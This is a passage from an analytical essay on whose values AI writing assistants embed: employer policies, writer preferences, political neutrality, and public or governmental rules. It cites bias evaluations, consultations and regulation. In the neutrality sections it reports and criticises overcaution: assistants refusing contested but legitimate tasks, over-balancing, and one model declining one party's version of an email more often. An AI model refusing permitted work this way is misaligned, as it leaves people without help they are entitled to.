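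Employers also have trouble checking whether a model follows their policies. *Whose Alignment?*, a 2026 study of models steered towards organisations' policies, found that in one domain models reached similar accuracy despite very different process-alignment scores, meaning that some applied the organisation's policy much more faithfully than others. The warehouse company's lawyers could test their instruction on a hundred customer letters, find no mistakes, and still not know how it would affect a grievance.

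### Choosing a tone for people who have not chosen one

Most writers give no instruction about tone, so somebody has to set a default. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, illustrated the general problem with a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director can't just give people what they want, because what they choose depends partly on the order. Sunstein and Thaler recommended that planners compare costs and benefits where they can. Where they can't, they might pick the option most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, require people to choose, or pick the option the fewest people opt out of. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, refined the first of these approaches to use what most people would choose if they had adequate information.

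A "Make it professional" command could have two settings: "firm", which keeps every complaint and demand but in calmer words, and "gentle", which may drop some of them. A vendor could apply the majority test by asking a sample of writers which they prefer. But the writers might choose "gentle" because, after years of seeing softened suggestions, they have come to think professional email sounds that way. Sunstein and Thaler recognise this circularity and say the majority test fails unless people would make the same choice from any starting point.

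The informed version is better. The vendor would show writers their own draft beside both rewrites, mark everything each rewrite had removed, and only then ask which they prefer. It should also ask how much they care. In Sunstein's example, 55% of people slightly prefer one option and 45% strongly prefer the other, and the planner should probably side with the 45%. Suppose that, out of 100 writers, 55 prefer gentle text and each lose one unit of satisfaction under the firm setting, while the other 45 each lose five units when the gentle setting removes their complaint. The total loss is 55 units under the firm default and 225 under the gentle one. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the second group loses more, since a writer can see and delete a complaint that the assistant kept and may never notice one that it dropped.

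Under active choice, the writer would have to pick a setting before the button did anything. Sunstein recommends this where people differ, know the subject and would rather choose for themselves, and where the planner knows too little to choose for them. Most of these conditions hold for the tone of one's own email. But the same person wants different tones for her manager and her sister, so choosing once at installation would not be enough, and a question before every rewrite would be a nuisance. In another paper, Sunstein warns that forcing people to choose when they would rather not is paternalistic. His compromise, "simplified active choosing", lets them take a default instead. A small menu beside the button, with "keep all my points" already selected, would be close to this.

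In the opt-out test, the vendor would count how many people reject each setting. If 10% of writers with the firm setting switched to gentle and 30% of those with the gentle setting switched to firm, firm would win. This is the cheapest test for a vendor to run and probably the worst for this purpose. A writer who has not noticed that her complaint is missing has no reason to switch from gentle, so the gentle setting would look better than it is. The count also means little if people seldom change settings.

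None of these tests shows whose choices should count. Well-informed warehouse managers might prefer the gentle setting for their staff, while well-informed staff might prefer the firm one. A vendor that consults only the administrators who renew the contract has chosen the employer over the writer before running any test.

### When suggestions sound like the writer

Sunstein thinks personalised defaults can avoid many of these difficulties if their designers are trustworthy. An assistant would infer each writer's preferred tone from earlier documents without asking. Experiments on writing assistants only partly support this idea.

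Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, studied whether an assistant's style could make some workers feel it was not meant for them. They had 738 American adults write a hypothetical email asking a manager for a promotion. One group received self-assured autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4, another received hesitant ones, and a control group wrote without an assistant. Earlier research had associated assertive workplace talk with men, so the researchers expected women and non-binary people to feel more included by the hesitant assistant.

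The assistant's style had no significant effect on perceived inclusion for either gender group. In every group, between 63% and 69% agreed that the assistant "was made for people like me". A designer who gave women a more hesitant assistant because of the older research would be acting on a stereotype that this experiment did not support.

Style did affect how much people felt the email was theirs. About 61% of those with hesitant suggestions reported a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with 48% or 49% of those with self-assured ones. For ownership of the message, the figures were roughly 55% and 43%. Yet people used more of the self-assured assistant's text, which made up 55% of the characters in their final emails, compared with 45% for the hesitant assistant's. Self-assured text presumably suited a request for promotion, so people used it even though the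 result felt less like their own. The study did not measure how assertive the participants normally were or whether either kind of email would have won a promotion.

An exploratory analysis of the same data suggests that feeling included protects the writer's sense of agency, a combined score for control and ownership on a scale of one to five. For participants other than men, the fitted equation implies that going from no AI text to all AI text lowers agency by about 2.8 points for someone with the lowest inclusion score but only 0.1 for someone with the highest. This is a correlation, though, and people who liked the assistant may simply have rated both inclusion and agency highly.

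*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested how personalising AI suggestions affects writers' sense of ownership. Its 176 participants wrote an email alone, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from Emma, an AI writing coach persona. For half of them, the assistant matched its suggestions to a short sample of their earlier writing. On a seven-point scale, ownership was about one point lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The tasks may explain some of that gap, since people may feel differently about a proposal and an email anyway. Style matching allows a cleaner comparison, because participants with and without it did the same tasks. It raised ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of AI text in the result by five percentage points.

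*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports the opposite result for ownership, finding that personalised AI undermined both autonomy and ownership in writing. The effect may depend on how the personalisation works, and two studies are too few to settle it. In the study with the favourable result, personalisation led people to accept more of the assistant's text and to feel that it was more their own. That is good if the text matches what they mean, but if the text is slanted, it gives them less reason to check for the slant.

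### What following the user can get wrong

Few people configure their software, so an assistant meant to follow the writer's values may in practice follow the vendor's defaults. The natural alternative is to infer her values from her past messages, which takes no effort from her. However, those messages show what she sent, which can differ from what she wanted to say. If she has spent five years writing carefully to a bad-tempered manager, the assistant will learn to be careful.

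What writers say they want can also differ from what they accept. A writer may say she wants her complaints kept and then accept a rewrite that drops them, perhaps because it reads well or because she is in a hurry. (Experiments on ordinary assistants would be needed to show whether people prefer rewrites whose distortions they object to.) A vendor that counts each acceptance as approval will misjudge what writers want. It would do better to ask occasionally about a particular change, with a question such as "This version leaves out your request for overtime. Is that what you want?", and to give the answer more weight than a hundred quick acceptances.

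Personalisation can also flatter people or fix them in their habits. Kirk and colleagues warn that a personalised model may reinforce a user's existing opinions and make her behave more like her past self, like other users the system classes as similar, or like the technology's own defaults. The last is a particular risk for writing tools. If the warehouse worker accepts softened sentences and the assistant stores them as examples of her style, it will later imitate its own wording as if it were hers. A vendor can reduce this risk by having the assistant learn only from text she typed unaided. Flattery is less dangerous when she asks for help expressing her view than when she asks whether it is correct, and an assistant can follow her style in the first case without agreeing with her in the second.

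The most serious worry is that employers will use the assistant to steer their workers. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one. The model provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal. The organisations that release, control or host the model may then add restrictions and requirements, such as following a company's style guide. Users tailor whatever is left. This arrangement is sensible for keeping abuse out of customer letters, but it puts the employer above the worker in every dispute between them, including her grievance.

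Employers can fairly reply that they have always told staff how to write on the company's behalf. That justifies applying their rules to letters to customers and most reports, but not to a grievance, a resignation, a message to a union representative or a complaint about safety. One remedy is to confine the employer's rules to text that employees write for the organisation. Where the assistant cannot tell whether a text is for the organisation, it could at least state that an organisational setting has changed a sentence, so that the worker could write that part herself.

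### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target. People's preferences change with context, the options they seem to have, and the influence of others, which is sometimes oppressive. A worker may ask for a meek letter because her workplace has never tolerated any other kind. Even a perfect model of her preferences would not show whether to help her write another one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI system meet the standards that suit its role, which for a general helper are those of a good assistant.

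They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. The people who rate a model's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom whether they would enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. The model still has to learn what each user wants, but it learns how to help from the standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several such norms. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what someone wants, and does not apply a preference from one setting in another without good reason. So it would not treat the worker's polite emails to customers as proof that she wants a polite grievance. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and leaves the decision to her. It respects her values and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade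 someone who wishes others harm out of anger, and might refuse to harm them directly.

These norms handle the grievance better than simply obeying either side would. The assistant would keep the accusation, perhaps ask for the dates of the two shifts, and decline to invent a third. It would also have grounds to resist the lawyers' instruction, because an assistant that helps someone write a complaint should not secretly serve the person it is about, just as a solicitor does not secretly act for both sides of a dispute.

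One weakness of this approach is that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a person's values to take priority over her immediate requests. An assistant could therefore override her request for a blunt letter because it assumes she values harmony. The norm against presuming certainty about her values should restrain it, but because the two norms conflict, a lot depends on the model's judgement. The norms also don't determine how blunt a letter should be once it contains everything she meant to say. Her own preference is probably the best guide to that, and asking her takes one click.

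## The view that the assistant should take no side

An assistant that follows the writer's values has to work out what they are, and it can guess wrong. Another answer is that the assistant should add no position of its own, because a tool used by people with many different views should leave their opinions unchanged.

### Why a shared tool might stay out of arguments

Good secretaries and translators already take no side in their work. A court interpreter who thinks a witness is lying still translates the whole story, without making it sound less convincing. A council secretary can type letters for members of rival parties on the same day, and nobody should be able to tell from the letters how the secretary votes.

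Despite its title, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to want AI to be neutral. Neutrality leaves people free to make their own decisions and respects those who disagree. It also suits political questions where nobody can be sure which side is right. News organisations, universities and governments often aim for neutrality because they serve people with opposing views, and the users of a word processor hold opposing views too.

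The case for neutrality is stronger for assistants built into everyday software, because employees can rarely switch away from them and one that favors a side can push a million writers in the same direction. A neutral assistant would not shift average opinion, and nobody would have to decide whose opinions it should promote.

### Four ways to finish one sentence

The comparison with interpreters is ambiguous about what "neutral" means. An interpreter is neutral by faithfully repeating one person's side, while a newsreader reports both sides. For a writing assistant, the word has at least four meanings, and they produce different text. Suppose a teacher writing to her school board types "Standardised tests are" and pauses.

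If neutrality means refusing contested topics, the assistant would make no suggestion. It would also decline to tidy her finished paragraph or summarise her colleagues' emails about testing. Somebody would have to keep the list of contested topics and decide whether school testing belongs on it.

If taking no side means balancing viewpoints, the assistant might suggest "a fair way to compare schools, according to supporters, but critics say they mostly reflect family income." That would suit an encyclopedia, but the teacher is trying to persuade the board, so she would have to delete half of it.

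An assistant that matches the writer's evident view would read the letter so far. It would offer "a poor use of teaching time" if she has complained that her pupils lose six weeks a year to test practice, or "the fairest comparison we have" if she has complained that grades mean different things at different schools. But if this is the first sentence of the letter, the assistant has nothing to match. It could guess her opinion from her job or age, but it would then be relying on a stereotype.

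In the last sense, neutrality means influencing the final text as little as possible, so that the letter contains what she would have written alone. The assistant would suggest nothing after "are", but would offer "unfair" once she typed "unf", because by then she has probably chosen the word. It would also correct her grammar or shorten the paragraph, as long as it kept every claim equally strong. This is the hardest kind of neutrality to check, since nobody can see the letter she would have written without help. Researchers would have to compare writers who have the assistant with similar writers who don't.

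### How researchers measure neutrality

Most tests of neutrality look at how a model answers questions and requests about politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that uses paired prompts. The tester picks a contested topic and writes two requests for the same task from opposing sides. For the teacher's topic, one might be "Argue that universities should require standardised tests" and the other "Argue that universities should drop standardised tests". The model answers each separately. A second model, the grader, then compares the two answers and scores them on three measures:

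- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines either request.

Anthropic averaged the results over 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic acknowledged that the order of the top four means little. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, as the grader, but also tried others. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

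The graders disagreed partly about what even-handedness means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A teacher who asked for an argument and got only a polite acknowledgement would probably agree with the stricter grader.

Claude's scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from fairer treatment of requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported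 that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

In October Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run site could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic had used, so it ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirror prompts. Two judge models from other companies rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with a high score, but with so few pairs the true rate could be as low as 82%.

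OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user has not asked for that, and refusing without good reason.

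The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while angry ones produced a moderate amount, with angry liberal questions producing more than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), politics, public policy and social issues account for about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about one in 575 of the political ones. That is still rare, assuming the grader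 detects bias reliably.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall asked the public to judge instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans anonymous answers side by side and asked which way each leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. People saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

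Those ratings date from May 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones rated. The researchers also caution that perceived slant is only one criterion among several. Still, the method can detect slant that a company's own grader could miss. A grader trained on text similar to the tested model's may have the same bias about what sounds neutral, whereas thousands of people with different politics are less likely to share one blind spot.

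### What the tests leave out

None of these three tests covers autocomplete, rewriting or summaries inside office software. Anthropic's tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence, all typed by a user as requests. Each test item is one short prompt and one reply. OpenAI tested only ChatGPT's text replies, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested answers to questions. The closest example to office writing is an email to a neighbour in one of the Stochastic Parrot's pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version in seven of ten tries and the Democratic version in one of ten. Ten tries of a single email are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model can behave differently when it drafts everyday messages.

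A good score in a company's own chatbot may not carry over to another company's product either. Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed in its published system prompt for Claude.ai, and it found that such instructions can make a substantial difference. Companies that build Claude into their own software do not have to follow Anthropic's standards on even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. The teacher therefore needs a score for her word processor, with its vendor's instructions in place.

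For her, a higher figure on the measure of opposing perspectives may even be worse. Anthropic's charts count a higher figure as better, which makes sense when somebody asks a chatbot about a policy. But a model that keeps adding opposing views to her letter to the school board would weaken her case.

A vendor could easily adapt the paired method. It could collect letters for and against testing, match them for length and anger, and press "Make it professional" on each. If the button removed 10% of the claims from one side's letters and 30% from the other's, it would be slanted, even if every rewritten letter looked reasonable alone. But a button that removed 30% from both would pass as neutral between the two sides of the testing debate, even though it favoured politeness over complaint in every letter. That neutrality would not help the warehouse worker who lost her complaint about Saturdays.

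### Why some lean is unavoidable

The main objection to neutrality is that no assistant can achieve it. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "Standardised tests are", it might rate "unfair" slightly more likely than "useful". An autocomplete that always shows the likeliest word would then show "unfair" to everyone who typed the same text, even though the model rated the two words almost equally.

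Choosing at random would not solve this. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 writers think the tests unfair, 300 think them useful, and 10% of people who see the word they disagree with accept it anyway. If the assistant always offers "unfair", 30 of the 300 switch, and 730 letters call the tests unfair. If it offers each word half the time, 35 of the 700 switch to "useful" and 15 of the 300 switch to "unfair", so 680 letters call the tests unfair. The second assistant treats both words equally but still shrinks the majority. The number stays at 700 only if the assistant offers neither word.

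Silence is possible at that point in the sentence, but many features cannot stay silent. A summary of forty emails has to leave most of them out. A rewrite has to use some word for the thing the writer is discussing. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible, so a rewrite might change "death tax" to "estate tax". A reader would probably find the result fairer, but the writer may have chosen "death tax" because she opposes it. (Inclusive-language checkers had raised the same dispute before AI models could rewrite whole paragraphs.)

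Fisher and colleagues add that the middle of the political spectrum is a position too, and that people on both sides reject it. Doing nothing can also favour whoever is already stronger. If an assistant refuses to help with rent disputes, a landlord with a lawyer loses very little, while a tenant without one may lose her only help. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly.

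Balance also depends on where the political centre is. A paragraph that gives equal space to public and private health insurance might seem fair in Ohio and strange in Britain. Anthropic's test mainly covers American debates, and OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties. Hall observed in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration demanded AI free of ideological bias without giving guidance on how to define or measure such bias.

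Models can also misjudge where the political centre is. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. If asked to balance a neutral article, such a model might make it lean right. Yet the closed models in the audit scored as markedly more progressive on cultural questions than the open ones, so a model's apparent opinions may not reliably predict which way its corrections will lean. The audit also relied on someone's prior judgement of which articles were neutral.

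### How close an assistant can get

Fisher and colleagues accept that perfect neutrality is impossible and argue for approximating it. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, just as some referees are much fairer than others though none is perfectly impartial. The public ratings support this view. Democrats and Republicans saw the same lean in the models, whereas each group should have seen a lean against its own side if perceived bias depended entirely on the rater's politics. Adding a simple instruction to be neutral also reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and left users more satisfied.

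The paper lists eight techniques. The first four in the table apply to a single reply, the next three to a model's behaviour as a whole, and the last to all the AI systems that people use.

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to respond | It frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as their legal rights |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | It can confuse people, and a bare fact may look like an endorsement |
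| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Replies get long, somebody must define "reasonable", and weak claims can look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | A label marks a slanted reply as slanted | The reply can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats users and comparable topics alike | It ignores differences that users want it to consider |
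| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own view | It may reinforce that view |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | People may be swayed even when they know about them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Users may face contradictory answers, and some of the models may be unsafe |

Three of these correspond closely to meanings that the teacher's sentence illustrated: refusal, reasonable pluralism (balance), and reflective neutrality (matching the writer). Having the least influence on the final text has no exact counterpart. Fisher and colleagues mostly discuss questions that people ask a chatbot, where the user has no text of her own for the model to change.

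Several of the techniques need more space or more choice than office software provides. An inline autocomplete suggestion is too short to hold five viewpoints or a note about bias. A diversity of models helps little when an employer has chosen the supplier, and Fisher and colleagues note that most models leaned the same way anyway.

System transparency looks more practical. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings, for example on economic and social questions, and describe its training data and the people who developed and tested it. Different countries and languages would have separate labels. An administrator could compare two labels before letting a new supplier's model into the company's email. The label would have to cover the rewrite button as well as the chatbot, because staff hardly use the chatbot.

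Different features probably need different kinds of neutrality. When the teacher asks the assistant what researchers think of standardised tests, balance is the better aim, because she wants to learn about the subject. When it edits her letter, it should influence the content as little as possible, because the opinions are hers. A summary of her colleagues' emails should report the objections about as prominently as they appeared in the thread. If nine colleagues opposed the tests and one supported them, giving each side half the summary would mislead her.

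### What neutrality costs the writer

Neutrality can deprive people of help when they have few other sources of it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. People asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. News coverage of such contests is often sparse, so a refusal leaves voters with less to base their decision on. Sparse coverage also gives a slanted answer more influence, which is a reason for an assistant to help voters weigh the options without recommending one.

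An assistant can also take a side by staying silent. Suppose a personnel officer is writing a guide to staff benefits, and the assistant helps with pensions, holidays and sick pay but offers nothing for the paragraph on parental leave for same-sex couples. The company has already decided to provide the leave, and she only needs to explain how to apply. The assistant has treated the paragraph as contested, and so has put those employees' benefit in a different category from everyone else's.

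Excessive balance has a similar effect. Fisher and colleagues asked models questions that they thought should be answered directly, about rights in the United Nations' declaration of human rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Both models are old now, and more recent versions of Claude refuse fewer political requests. But the difference between the two models' answers shows that developers can disagree about which questions are open.

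A critic can also take an assistant's refusal to judge as a sign of bias. Ruiz (2026), in *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, an article on the partisan site NewsBusters, complained that Claude would not say which was dirtier, a Democrat endorsing a Republican or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator. "Dirtier" is a matter of opinion, and a single hostile example proves little about Claude.

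The hardest cases involve facts that people dispute along party lines. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on every topic and to try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where there is more than one legitimate view. Both rules allow a model to say plainly that human activity is causing climate change, although many voters disagree. They also require somebody to decide which questions are settled. On the teacher's topic, for example, researchers can measure how well test scores predict university grades, but their findings would not determine how much weight a school should give the scores.

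An assistant that matches the writer's view, or tries to have no influence, has a problem when the writer is wrong. If a colleague drafts a newsletter that blames recent warming on the sun, either kind of assistant would help finish the false sentence. Replacing it with a true one would attribute to the colleague a claim they didn't make. A human editor would usually leave the sentence alone and question it in the margin, and an assistant could do the same with the word processor's existing comment feature.

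## The view that the public should decide

The fourth view is that the public should decide, through organised consultation or law, what values an assistant carries if hundreds of millions of people cannot easily avoid it. The earlier views leave this decision to a company, an employer or the person typing, so people who receive the text or are affected by the opinions it spreads have no say.

### Why a writing tool might be a public matter

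Households can't choose who supplies their water, so a public body sets the purity standard. Office software has more competition, but employees can't shop around for the software they use at work. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition and consumer law, estimates in its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's business software for their daily work. Technical standards offer another precedent. Standards bodies usually consult manufacturers and safety experts before setting the shape of a plug, because everyone then has to use it.

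Another argument is based on fairness. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has suggested that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. For example, a warehouse manager and a worker may never agree on how blunt an email should be, but both might accept a rule on which they had equal votes. The AI developer OpenAI concedes part of this argument in *Collective alignment* (2025), which states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and calls a model's defaults "powerful".

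The comparison with water also suggests a limit to what the public should decide. Regulators set purity standards but don't tell households what to cook. In the same way, public rules could require honesty, disclosure and ease of switching without dictating which opinions an assistant may suggest.

### Turning votes into training

The best-documented attempt to train a model on public input comes from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. On Polis, a platform for online deliberation, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers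 supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, leaving 275 statements.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score, called group-aware consensus, by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose the groups were workers and managers, voting on "A rewrite should keep every complaint". If 95% of workers and 60% of managers agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. With three workers to every manager, 86% of all voters would have agreed, but the statement would still fall below the cut-off of 0.723 used in the real exercise. The researchers set that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution at the time.

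People mostly agreed with one another. The median score was 0.70, and on a typical statement the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points.

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses such instructions to pick the better of two responses, and its choices help train the final model. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with no other differences between them.

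About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and access for disabled people. The resulting models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. The public model also seemed to decline more often to give opinions on political survey questions.

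These differences are consistent with the public constitution, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The constitution also didn't specify how to resolve conflicts between principles, which left those trade-offs to the model.

This approach would be harder to apply to a writing tool, because the participants were voting on a chatbot. One of their principles is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic", which would weaken a letter of complaint. The scoring method also favours principles that all the groups already support, so it would tend to drop rules on which workers and managers disagree, such as whether a rewrite keeps a complaint.

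In 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts whose ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

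OpenAI tried two ways of drafting amendments to close these gaps. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against people's written reasons. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content, among others, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

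The staff had a reasonable case for keeping the final say. Participants judged single answers and had no occasion to consider, for instance, whether a permissive rule would help someone run a mass political persuasion campaign. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledged that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

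No one seems to have published a public consultation on rewrites, summaries or autocomplete in office software. One would be cheap to run. A panel of senders and recipients could compare a worker's original email with several rewrites and vote on which changes the rewrite button should be allowed to make.

### What three governments require

A company decides how far to follow a public consultation, but a government can make its values a condition of buying the company's product. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily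 see them.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Agencies check compliance mostly through the usage policies and model descriptions that vendors hand over. Vendors must also give users a way to report bad outputs. Under the order, agencies can cancel a contract if the vendor doesn't fix a breach, and charge the vendor for removing the model.

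The order does not bind private customers, though a vendor that sells one assistant to a federal department and a warehouse company has a reason to keep a single version. The order's idea of neutrality is also contestable, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The president has therefore already decided one of the disputed questions.

China goes much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which the Communist Party defines, and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Under a technical standard of February 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden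 ones, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures cover an assistant in a word processor on general sale, but not a tool that a company builds purely for internal use.

The European Union's AI Act prescribes no political outlook for a writing tool. It bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but softening an email would rarely meet that test. A more relevant rule, originally due to start in August 2026 and enforced by national authorities, requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. The Act exempts assistants that perform standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Correcting the warehouse worker's spelling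 would clearly be exempt, but deleting her complaint arguably would not, since it changes what the email says. Even then, she and her manager could learn from the mark only that a machine had been involved, not what it had removed.

### Who may switch the assistant on

A government can also leave the assistant's values alone and regulate how the assistant reaches people. The most advanced case is in Australia, where the competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025 over the addition of Copilot to household subscriptions. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the company told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The annual price of a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. Microsoft also had a "Classic" plan that kept the old features and price without Copilot, but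 subscribers saw it only after clicking "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

Microsoft apologised and offered refunds, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, but it is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a review of the defence by the law firm Maddocks, explains that Microsoft admits its emails never mentioned the Classic plan. Microsoft argues that continual new features are the essence of a software subscription, and that Classic was an offer to retain customers already leaving. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because an email that sets out someone's choices but omits the cheaper one can mislead even if the company mentions it elsewhere. The court had not ruled when the review appeared in July 2026.

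Other regulators have reacted differently to similar conduct. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, concerned that Microsoft had moved customers by default to a more expensive plan. Britain's CMA opened its own on 27 July. It has made no finding and promises an update by the end of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, gives the British prices as £84.99 a year for a Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for the Classic version. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint from the consumer group Consumer NZ.

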